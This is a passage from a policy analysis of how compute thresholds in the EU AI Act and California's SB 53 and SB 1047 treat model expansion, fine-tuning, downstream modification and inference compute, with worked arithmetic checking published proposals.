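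A developer can also enlarge a model partway through training, then keep training it. It might copy layers and stack the copies, or widen each layer. To turn a dense model into a mixture of experts, it copies each feed-forward network several times, adds a router, and trains further until the copies specialise. In each case the larger model starts with much of what the smaller one learned.

Pistillo and Villalobos report that expansion saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The range comes from half a dozen studies of different methods. LiGO, which learns how to map the small model's parameters onto the large one, saved 44.7% for BERT-Base and 22.5% for GPT2-Medium. Another method, Mango, saved 39.2% for BERT-Base, 59.9% for a small GPT model and 76.4% for DeiT-B, an image classifier. The top of the range is therefore weak evidence about language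 models. BERT-Base and GPT2-Medium are also tiny, with about 110 million and 350 million parameters.

The size of a saving depends just as much on whether it counts the small model's own training. LiGO started from trained models half the size of the final one. If a half-size model trained on as many tokens as the large one would have needed, it used half as much compute. For BERT-Base, expansion used another 55.3% of the compute needed to train from scratch, which would bring the total to 105%. The developer would then save nothing under a cumulative count. Expansion saves compute overall only if the first model takes little compute to train. In a comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos reproduce, the small model took 1% of the total and the grown model needed about half the usual compute.

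Pistillo and Villalobos suggest lowering the compute thresholds for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest compute saving. They were partly concerned that a law might count only the compute used after the expansion. The Commission's rule on incorporated parameters and California's rule on modified models both prevent this. When a developer copies one network into eight experts, the network's original training should count once, as the shared base of a merged model does.

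The rest is an ordinary efficiency gain of about a factor of two. No law lowers its threshold for a developer that uses a better algorithm, so it would be odd to lower it only for expansion.

### The 15% rule

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed in January 2025 that fine-tuning should count once it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model, whether in one step or several. Executive Order 14110 was still in force then and did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. They objected that counting all fine-tuning, which the EU does, would include fine-tuning that only makes a model safer or easier to use, and that regulators could not follow the tens of thousands of modified models online.

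The figure comes from the scaling law in the *Chinchilla* study, which DeepMind published in 2022. Pistillo and Villalobos take the random variation in a model's loss to be about 1%, so a cut of 2% is large enough to be confident that the model has improved. They then ask how much more compute produces that cut if loss falls with compute to the power of −0.15:

$$\left(\frac{C'}{C}\right)^{-0.15} = 0.98 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{C'}{C} = 0.98^{-1/0.15} \approx 1.144$$

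The increase is 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies the exponent to the whole loss. In the *Chinchilla* law, 1.69 of the loss is a floor that training cannot remove, and the exponent of about 0.15 applies only to the rest. For the Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the law predicts a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 can still fall. A 2% cut in the total is 0.039, or about 16% of that remainder. With the same exponent, this requires raising compute to roughly three times the original. By their criterion, fine-tuning would start to count at an increase of around 200%.

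Correcting the number would not fix the rule, because pretraining loss is the wrong measure for most post-training. The *Chinchilla* law predicts the effect of more pretraining, but reinforcement learning trains a model to give correct answers, and can greatly improve those answers without making the model any better at predicting web text. Under the 15% rule, o1's extra training would not have counted, since it took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. R1-Zero's extra training would have counted, since it took 20% of its base model's. The rule would therefore exclude the training that seems to have produced the larger improvement per operation.

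Pistillo and Villalobos chart three families of fine-tuned models, including the mathematics model Minerva, that improved considerably on narrow tasks with less than 10% extra compute. They also mention UL2R, a method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1–1% of the pretraining compute. They treat such cases as exceptions to a general rule that fine-tuning rarely adds new abilities. That was a fair reading of the research on fine-tuning up to 2024, but such gains have become common with reasoning models.

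They also claim that, with the 15% rule, the American threshold would cover models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. This doesn't follow. Adding 15% to such a model gives 1.7 × 10^25, less than a fifth of the threshold. For an increase of exactly 15% to reach 10^26, the original training must have used:

$$\frac{10^{26}}{1.15} \approx 8.7 \times 10^{25}$$

A model that started at 1.5 × 10^25 operations would need another 8.5 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning to reach the 10^26 threshold, more than five times its original training. The mistake probably arose because 1.5 × 10^25 is 15% of the threshold itself. The error matters because they argued that enforcement would be manageable since fewer than ten developers had trained models above 1.5 × 10^25, but the rule as they wrote it would have applied to far fewer.

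The rule also means that a small increase in fine-tuning can cause a jump in the counted total. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9.0 × 10^25 operations. If it fine-tunes the model with another 1.3 × 10^25, or 14.4% of the pretraining amount, none of the fine-tuning counts, and the model stays below the American threshold even though its true total is 1.03 × 10^26. If the fine-tuning takes 1.4 × 10^25, or 15.6%, all of it counts and the model is covered.

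There is little reason to accept these problems when one company trains a model from start to finish, because it knows how much compute each stage used and can add up the figures. A minimum makes more sense for the thousands of people who adapt a model that another company trained.

### When updates become a new model

Developers usually keep training a model after releasing it. Suppose a company releases a model trained with 8.0 × 10^25 operations, then updates it every two months, each time using another 5 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning. The fourth update brings the total to exactly 10^26. The fifth, ten months after the first release, brings it to 1.05 × 10^26 and makes the model a frontier model under California law, though it may be hardly any better than the previous version.

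The company might have had duties much earlier. Under SB 53's intention test, it was arguably a frontier developer during the first run if it planned all five updates from the beginning, but not if it decided on each update separately. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which it had done.

After a model crosses the threshold, SB 53 requires a new transparency report for an update only if it produces a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of the existing one. The law does not define "substantially". Under SB 1047, the vetoed California bill that preceded it, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model, and less fine-tuning would have created only a "derivative". All the updates in this example are far below those amounts.

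Under the European guidelines' lifecycle rule, all the updates count as one model whose total training compute keeps growing, and only a new large pretraining run starts a new model.

The guidelines are harder to apply when a provider makes several models from one base. A provider might pretrain a base model with 7 × 10^24 operations, then use another 2 × 10^24 to train a chat model from it and the same amount to train a reasoning model. Each model's training then totals 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold. If both count as part of a single model's lifecycle, the total could be 1.1 × 10^25, which is above it. Counting each branch separately makes more sense, because the additional training of one model did not improve the other.

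Compute is a poor guide to which updates deserve a new assessment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored seven points higher than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, equal to about half a year of frontier progress, although the two models had nearly the same pretraining loss. A rule like SB 1047's would probably have classed such an update as a derivative if Anthropic had made it by reinforcement learning on the same base model. SB 53's vaguer wording allows for considering how much the model's abilities have changed, which is a better basis for a report about its risks.

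## Fine-tuning a model that someone else trained

Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 6 × 10^25 operations. A second company downloads it and trains it further with another 5 × 10^25, which costs about $70 million at $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, which is above the American threshold of 10^26, although neither company used that many on its own. A law based on training compute needs to specify whether the second company is now a regulated developer and who is responsible for the changes it made.

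### The European one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't settle the question. Recital 97 mentions that companies may modify or fine-tune models into new ones, but no article says when this makes them providers. The European Commission's guidelines fill the gap. A company that modifies someone else's model, called a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion for a significant change is:

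$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

In the example, the limit is 2 × 10^25 operations. The second company used 5 × 10^25, or 83% of the original compute, so it becomes a provider.

Some modifiers can't be expected to know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it. For them, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold. If the original model has systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Otherwise it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

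The substitute can be much stricter than the normal rule. If the first company in the example had published nothing about its training, the second company's limit would fall from 2 × 10^25 to 3.3 × 10^24. For a model without systemic risk that took 9 × 10^24 operations, the limit would fall from 3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22, a factor of 90. A modifier therefore has good reason to find out how much compute was used to train the original model. It can usually calculate this for an open-weight model, because the formula 6ND needs only the number of active parameters and training tokens.

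The compute a modifier must count also depends on the original model. If that model has systemic risk, the modifier must use the cumulative count. If not, only operations that directly update the parameters count, so a modifier that uses reinforcement learning can apparently leave out the compute used to generate attempts. That compute is 40% of the total when a model trains on half its attempts.

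It can also be unclear who the modifier is. Many companies fine-tune closed models through the owner's paid interface and never receive the parameters. The guidelines suggest that control over the parameters may be an important factor. If the owner counts as the modifier, the extra training is part of its own model's lifecycle, and the customer is not a modifier.

The Commission's first draft set a much lower, fixed limit of about 3 × 10^21 operations, a third of the threshold then proposed for general-purpose models, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. A company training Llama 3.1 405B further would have reached that limit after 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 5.2 trillion under the final rule.

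The one-third rule appears not to have changed in 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has added questions and answers that cover modified models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* says they explain how obligations may change depending on how much a model is modified and who has operational control over the resulting system. Enforcement has also begun, with the first formal requests to providers dated 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

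### What a modifier has to do

Most modifiers that become providers have to document only the modification, including the new training data. Their copyright policy and public summary of training content also cover only the data they added. The European Commission says in its FAQ that it expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The second company in the example has all these duties, because the original model's training compute is well above 10^25 operations. The first company keeps its own duties for the original model.

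A modification can also take a model over the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and the modifier adds 3 × 10^24. The modifier has used more than a third of the original compute, so it is a provider. It must also count the original compute, which brings its total to 1.1 × 10^25, over the threshold. But if it adds only 2.5 × 10^24, or 31%, the compute criterion doesn't make it a provider, even though the total of 1.05 × 10^25 is still over the threshold. The original provider's model remains below the threshold, so probably nobody would notify the Commission about the modified one.

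### Who answers for smaller changes

Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modification that uses less than one third of the original model's training compute. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it didn't make. An exception may apply if the modifier puts the model on the market under its own name or trademark.

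The Act doesn't require those who modify a model to tell the original provider what they have done, which is awkward for the provider. Orrick recommends that providers write reporting duties, audit rights and compensation for fines into their licences. That can work for commercial licences, but a developer whose open-source licence restricts the right to modify or redistribute the model may lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models. The guidelines allow proportionate terms that restrict dangerous uses.

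The guidelines also do not address whether several small modifications add up. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case they do. The problem is harder when different companies make the modifications. If one company adds 30% to a model's training and another then adds 30% to the new total, the final model has had 69% more training than the original, but neither company has added more than a third to the training of the model it started with.

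Most businesses that build on these models stay far below the limit. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sells chatbots based on GPT-4 under its own brand. The company writes its own prompts and lets the model look things up in customers' documents, but doesn't change the parameters. It was unsure whether this made it a model provider, and concluded that it did not. It keeps technical documentation anyway, partly because its developers need it.

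### Two readings of California's law

California's SB 53 has no rule specifically for downstream modifiers. How it applies to them depends on how two definitions combine, both of which the California Department of Technology reproduces.

The definition of a frontier model counts the original training run and modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". It doesn't require the same company to have done both. So the finished model in the example, with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, is probably a frontier model.

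However, the duties apply to frontier developers. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the technical specifications in the definition of a frontier model.

On a cumulative reading, those specifications include the rule for adding up the compute, so the original run counts towards the second company's total. That makes the second company a frontier developer, but not the first, whose own model took only 6 × 10^25 operations.

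On a narrow reading, a person "has used" only the computing power it used itself. The second company used 5 × 10^25 operations, so it wouldn't be a frontier developer either. Under California's law, the model would then be a frontier model with no frontier developer, and nobody would have to publish a transparency report for it.

The narrow reading seems to fit the words better. If training a frontier model were enough, the clause about what the person has used would be almost unnecessary, though it also covers training runs still in progress. The legislature's instructions to the Department of Technology also support the narrow reading, because the term is meant to cover frontier-model developers that are "themselves at the frontier" of AI, which implies that some are not. However, it would be strange for the legislature to define a frontier model by its total compute and then leave some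 of those models without a responsible company. A court could reasonably accept either reading.

Curl (2025) writes in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, that the statute seems to require a cumulative count, but sees problems with or without one. Airbnb uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models extensively. If it fine-tuned one for customer service, a cumulative count might make it a frontier developer, although its business has nothing to do with advancing AI. Without a cumulative count, companies that sell AI applications, such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI, could fine-tune open-weight models and deploy near-frontier systems with little oversight.

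The Airbnb example works only if the Qwen model is already close to the threshold. Qwen2.5-32B took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to pretrain, so Airbnb would have to add more than 27 times as much to reach 10^26. The choice of reading matters only when the total is above 10^26 and the modifier's own share is below it. Curl's concern would be justified for an open-weight model that had already passed 10^26. SB 53 sets no minimum for fine-tuning, so on the cumulative reading even 10^22 operations, which cost about $14,000, could make a company a frontier developer, or a large frontier developer if it had Airbnb's revenue.

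The concern about application companies is also narrower than it seems. If the original model is above 10^26 operations, its developer is a frontier developer on either reading and has to report on it. The narrow reading does not cover the effect of the modification, or models like the one in the example, which pass the threshold only when the second company modifies them.

A cumulative count is also hard to apply when the original developer doesn't publish its compute. Curl notes that Alibaba hadn't done so for Qwen, so both the modifier and the regulator have to estimate it. SB 53 doesn't provide a substitute figure for such cases, as the Commission does.

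Curl proposes to keep the cumulative count for models but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. The term would then cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Whether it would cover Cursor, or a bank that employs hundreds of machine learning engineers, is less clear. Curl suggests that the Department of Technology could make the change, but the department can only recommend it to the legislature. New York and Illinois, which copied California's definition, may face the same dispute.

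### SB 1047's fixed limit

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the governor vetoed, had addressed the problem more directly a year earlier. It would have regulated "covered models" trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

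Below that limit, the fine-tuned model would have been a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have kept much of the responsibility. The developer would have had to test in advance whether derivatives could pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and take reasonable care to prevent it. The bill thus settled a question that the European guidelines leave open.

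The bill's drafting was less careful on cheap modifications. It listed a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which corresponds to about 7 × 10^24 operations at $2 per GPU-hour. A copy fine-tuned for $14,000 was therefore not listed, though the legislature can hardly have meant to leave it out. The bill's definition of post-training modifications included removing a model's safeguards against misuse, which can be cheap.

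The bill also had a gap that left out the modified model in the example. The second company's 5 × 10^25 operations exceed the threshold for fine-tuning, but the original model, at 6 × 10^25, was never a covered model. The modified model would have been covered only if the bill had counted the two companies' compute together towards 10^26, which it didn't.

The table shows which company each rule would regulate for the finished model. It adds two cases in which the original model is above the American threshold. "Original" is the company that trained the original model, and "modifier" is the one that trained it further.

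| Rule | 6 × 10^25, then 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26, then 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26, then 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU one-third rule | Modifier (83%) | Probably original (25%) | Probably original (0.005%) |
| SB 53, cumulative reading | Modifier | Modifier | Modifier |
| SB 53, narrow reading | Nobody | Nobody for the changes; original for its own model | Nobody for the changes; original for its own model |
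| SB 1047 | Probably nobody | Modifier | Original, if the copy counts as a derivative |

In the second case, the modifier does the same amount of training as in the first but starts from a larger model. As a result, it no longer counts as a provider under the European rule but now counts as a developer under SB 1047.

### For and against a relative test

The European Commission defends its relative test by pointing out that the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. When a modifier trains all the parameters of a dense model, the number of parameters cancels out:

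$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{6\,N\,D_{\text{modification}}}{6\,N\,D_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{modification}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

A modifier therefore meets the test if it used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The test applies equally to small and large models. It also suits duties about training data, because a company that has added that much data has something to document, unlike the many businesses that fine-tune on a few thousand examples.

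But the limit also rises with the amount of data used to train the original model, which the Commission's argument doesn't explain. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on another 1 trillion tokens takes 50% as much compute as the original training if the model was first trained on 2 trillion tokens, but only about 6% if it was first trained on 18 trillion. A higher limit for the second model makes some sense, because scaling laws predict that the same extra data will improve it less. But that prediction holds only for more training of the same kind as the original.

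DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B on R1's reasoning examples made the model much better at competition mathematics than large-scale reinforcement learning did. Even on a generous estimate, the fine-tuning took only about 4.6 × 10^21 operations. That might have made DeepSeek a provider under the Commission's draft limit of 3 × 10^21, but it is roughly 250 times less than the final limit, which is a third of the original model's compute. Large-scale reinforcement learning can also stay below the final limit, since R1-Zero's took only about a fifth of its base model's compute.

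Training that uses little compute can also make a model more dangerous without making it more capable, for example by removing its refusals to help with weapons. Endal and colleagues criticise the one-third rule for this reason and because it is hard to apply without information from the original provider. They cite Hacker and Holweg (2025), who would treat any fine-tuning that substantially changes a model's behaviour or risk profile as a substantial modification.

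A lower fraction would help little. Even the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed is about 100 times too high to cover DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Qwen, and a fraction low enough to cover it would also cover many harmless adaptations.

A relative limit is also lenient where systemic risk is highest, because it lets companies add more compute to larger models. In the example, a company can add almost 2 × 10^25 operations to the original model without becoming a provider, which is almost twice the amount at which the EU presumes that a model trained from scratch has high impact capabilities. A fixed limit like SB 1047's avoids this problem, but it is just as bad at catching modifications that use little compute.

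The better argument for a high limit is that the original provider is often better placed than the modifier to deal with small changes. The European Commission shifts the duties at one third partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. By the same logic, the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Anyone who releases a powerful open-weight model knows that people will try to remove its safeguards, and can test before the release how easily they could do it. Thousands of modifiers can't usefully repeat that work, and those who want to misuse the model wouldn't report to a regulator. The argument is weaker when a modification greatly improves the model's abilities with little compute, because the original provider may not expect it.

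For such gains, the Commission can fall back on its general test of significant change, since the one-third figure is only indicative. *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a report for the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses measuring such changes by comparing the two models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions, as well as by proxies such as compute and data. Comparing the models could detect what DeepSeek did to Qwen, but it would require access to both, and a modifier could learn the result only after finishing the training. Differences in individual answers would also need careful interpretation, because a model that has only learned a company's house style will answer almost every question differently.

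## Computation spent when the model is used

A model can produce better results without more training if its user uses more computation on each task. This inference compute doesn't change the model's parameters or its training compute, so the model's legal status stays the same. The same model may use a hundred tokens to answer one question and 50 million to answer another.

### Ways to spend more on a task

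The most common way to use more computation when running a model is to have it reason for longer. A model such as o1 splits a problem into steps, checks them and tries again when one fails. An agent, a model with access to tools such as a programming environment, can continue like this for hours, running code and revising it.

A user can also have the model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

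$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one correct solution. More attempts don't help if the model can never solve the problem. The user also has to identify a correct attempt. Automatic tests can do this for a computer program. For other tasks, people use a majority vote or a second model as a judge, and both methods are sometimes wrong.

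In search, a program explores partial solutions, scores them and continues with the promising ones. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero ran its network thousands of times to look ahead through possible moves. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, puts its playing strength at 5,185 points with this search and 3,055 without it. The best human players were in the low 3,000s.

Several models can also share a task, with one planning the work, others doing parts of it and another checking the results. Under the European guidelines, a developer that merges the parameters of three models has to add up their training compute. If the three models only exchange messages, they remain separate, and no rule seems to require adding up their compute. Three models trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP each would then all stay below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although training them took 2.4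 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

### The cost of one task and of a model's lifetime

Generating text takes only forward passes, so the usual estimate is:

$$C_{\text{inference}} \approx 2NT$$

Running a model takes about 2NT operations, where N is the number of active parameters and T is the number of tokens. DeepSeek-V3, with 37 billion active parameters, uses about 7.4 × 10^14 operations for a 10,000-token answer. A task of 50 million tokens takes 3.7 × 10^18, about a millionth of the compute used to pretrain the model.

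Over a model's lifetime, however, inference can exceed training. If people generate 10^15 tokens with DeepSeek-V3, the total is:

$$2 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{15} = 7.4 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is 22 times the 3.3 × 10^24 operations used in pretraining. Because a training token takes three times as many operations as a generated one, inference uses more computation than pretraining once users have generated more than three times as many tokens as the model trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, that is 44 trillion tokens. Ord puts this point at the number of training tokens because the essay leaves out the difference in operations per token.

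OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day in 2024, according to a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. At that rate, generating 44 trillion tokens would take 15 months, and generating 10^15 would take 27 years. Capacity has grown since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold.

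A developer that expects heavy use has reason to use more compute for training, because a better-trained model needs less computation per answer. Epoch AI calculates that if a developer can make up for β fewer factors of ten in training compute with α more in inference compute, total compute is lowest when training takes a share α/(α + β) of it. That share is 58% when α is 1.4 and β is 1. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that planning for many attempts per problem favours small models trained on far more data than usual. Such models would appear harmless under a threshold based on parameter count.

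### Measured exchange rates

Researchers usually state the trade-off between inference and training compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Pistillo and Villalobos say that 2–3 orders of magnitude of extra inference compute generally replace about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute. In mathematics and coding, they say 5–6 orders replace 3–4.

Both rates come from a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, whose results Epoch AI lists by technique. The table compares them with later figures.

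| Source and method | Extra inference, in orders | Training compute replaced, in orders |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson, search in game-playing models | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, many attempts with cheap checking | 6 | 3 |
| Villalobos and Atkinson, many attempts with expensive checking | 1.45 | 1 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, general | 2–3 | About 2 |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 5–6 | 3–4 |
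| Ord, rule of thumb | 1 | 0.7 |
| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions | 1.2 (stated as 1.4) | 1 |

The rate for mathematics and coding seems to come from repeated attempts at problems whose answers are easy to check, but the 2023 list gives savings of 3 orders of magnitude for that method, not 4. The general rate presumably assumes that a developer combines several techniques, since no listed technique saves 2 orders of magnitude unless answers are easy to check. The list has no figure for step-by-step reasoning, now the most common method, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

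*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate based on published test results, with models grouped by estimated training compute. The best models trained with about 10^25 FLOP generated 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while the best trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. The post gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but the two figures differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude.

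A smaller model also needs fewer operations for each token, so comparing token counts overstates how much more inference compute it uses. If the tenfold difference in training compute is split evenly between parameters and data, the larger models have 3.2 times as many parameters, and the smaller ones needed only about 4.5 times as much inference compute to reach the same score. The comparison is still rough, because the models differ in age and training method and most developers of closed models don't publish their compute. It suggests that the old general rate was about right for a tenfold saving in training compute.

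In some cases, weaker models have also matched or beaten stronger ones by using more computation to answer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters that performed as well as OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own answers, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

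### Where the exchange stops

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much extra inference compute improves benchmark scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, though they used only 12 of its problems. Going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test. Going from 16,000 to 10 million also added 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical advice.

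Much of the difference depends on whether the model gets feedback on its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, repeated submissions added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and only 9 when they didn't. A programmer can get such feedback by running the code, but someone who asks for a business forecast can't. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) similarly finds, in a simplified mathematical model, that extra inference helps more than extra training when the method of scoring answers is good and the task is easy enough.

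Hacking is a task with good feedback. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures cybersecurity tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and estimates the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that using more computation improved results on an offensive security benchmark but brought no meaningful gain on a defensive one.

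The limits also move as models improve. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released up to February 2026 and reported no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues tested five models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and the oldest and newest did level off. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had probably reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview, the newest, probably leveled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

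Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, tested whether long-running agents do better than simple repetition. They gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on 14 open-ended problems and rated the best solution so far on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. Simple repetition has a known rate of improvement on this scale. If one group contains n independent attempts and another m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best of all, so the first group wins with odds of n to m. The difference in rating is therefore:

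$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{n}{m}$$

Making ten times as many attempts and keeping the best one always adds 400 Elo points. The agents often improved faster than this at first, but all four improved slower than this at the largest budgets. On one packing problem, splitting 100 million tokens among three sessions beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355. This result limits what can be claimed about teams of agents, because these systems could already call on subagents. A steady gain in Elo doesn't imply a steady gain in ability, because even a weak model gains 400 points when only the best of its ten attempts counts.

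More training still raises the highest score a model can reach by using more tokens. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and in every period scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens.

### Can 10^24 stand in for 10^26?

No current threshold counts the computation spent when a model is used. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies the EU AI Act, the revoked US order and a non-binding British code as not addressing it. The paper's list omits the American state laws and South Korea's decree, but these also count only the compute used to train or modify a model. Inference counts toward the total only when it helps to make a model, for example by generating training data or attempts in reinforcement learning.

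Ansari illustrates the gap with a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that uses more inference. No measurement supports these two numbers. The smaller model would need about 200 times as many tokens at the rate of 1.2 orders of magnitude more inference for each order of magnitude less training, or about 700 times as many by Ord's rule of thumb.

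Suppose the larger model answers in 1,000 tokens. The smaller one needs 200,000 to 700,000 tokens, which is affordable. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and a good balance of parameters and data has about 90 billion parameters, so generating half a million tokens takes 9 × 10^16 operations. Even at 5% utilisation, one H100 chip can do this in half an hour, which costs about $1 at $2 per GPU-hour.

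But the owner of the larger model can also use more compute at inference. If the larger model reasons for 50,000 tokens, the smaller one needs 10 to 36 million to match it, and may stop improving long before that. Except on tasks whose answers are easy to check, the measured savings for language models are only about one order of magnitude of training compute, so a saving of two is an extrapolation. The example is plausible when the answer can be checked and the larger model answers quickly, but the two models are probably not equivalent in general. Ord's own example, in which 10,000 times as much inference raises a 10^24 model to the level of a 10^27 model, is even less likely to hold.

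### Why inference is hard to put in a definition

Inference compute depends on each query, whereas training compute is the same for everyone who uses a model. The developer sets some limits and defaults, but users can choose a longer reasoning mode, run the model a thousand times or build software that does so. With an open-weight model, the developer doesn't know how much computation users run. Ord describes the difference as one between regulating dangerous objects and regulating dangerous uses of objects.

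Counting all the computation used for inference over a model's lifetime would mostly measure the model's popularity. After DeepSeek-V3 had processed 10^15 tokens, its training and inference would total 7.7 × 10^25 operations, more than seven times the EU threshold, but the model would be no more capable than at its release. Counting inference per task avoids this problem but makes the model's legal status depend on whichever customer uses the most computation on a task. The law would also classify the model months after its release, when thousands of people may already have copied it.

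### Ord's wider analysis

In an essay from early 2025, Ord considers what happens if developers put most of their additional compute into running models. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, a company can run only 1% as many copies on the same hardware, so a new model has less immediate impact. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give governments time to study them. People with more money would get better answers, and companies could spread the work over many smaller data centres, which governments would find harder to monitor.

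The essay also argues that stolen or open-weight models would matter less, because whoever runs them still has to pay for inference. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a revised version from October, makes an exception for a person who wants help with a weapon, because that person needs good answers to only a few questions and heavy inference makes more models good enough to provide them. The $1 estimate above suggests cost would not be much of an obstacle.

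The first version also says that inference could break the strategy of governing AI through training compute thresholds, while the second says only that inference complicates this strategy. The milder view fits the later evidence better. Highly trained models also benefit from inference, often more than weaker ones, so they tend to stay ahead. Ord's scenario also assumed that pretraining would advance slowly or not at all, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen unusually fast since early 2026.

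### Proposals

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert inference compute above the "compute-optimal" level into training compute and add it to the total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has an optimal level of 10^11 operations per request, but the developer uses 10^15. They describe this as an increase of three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and treat it as equivalent to two orders of magnitude more training compute, which brings the model to 10^26 FLOP.

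The baseline of 10^11 operations is a bigger problem, because a 90-billion-parameter model needs 1.8 × 10^11 operations for a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would be more than three orders of magnitude above the optimal level, and any long answer would put the model over the EU threshold. A legislator could choose a more sensible baseline, but would still need a conversion rate that holds for both medical advice and hacking.

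Ord mentions a simpler correction, in which a law could cover all models above 10^26 FLOP, plus those above 10^24 FLOP that have been trained to use long reasoning. This avoids counting tokens, and developers would know before release whether a model is covered. But such training has become so common that the rule would in practice lower the threshold to 10^24 FLOP for most new models.

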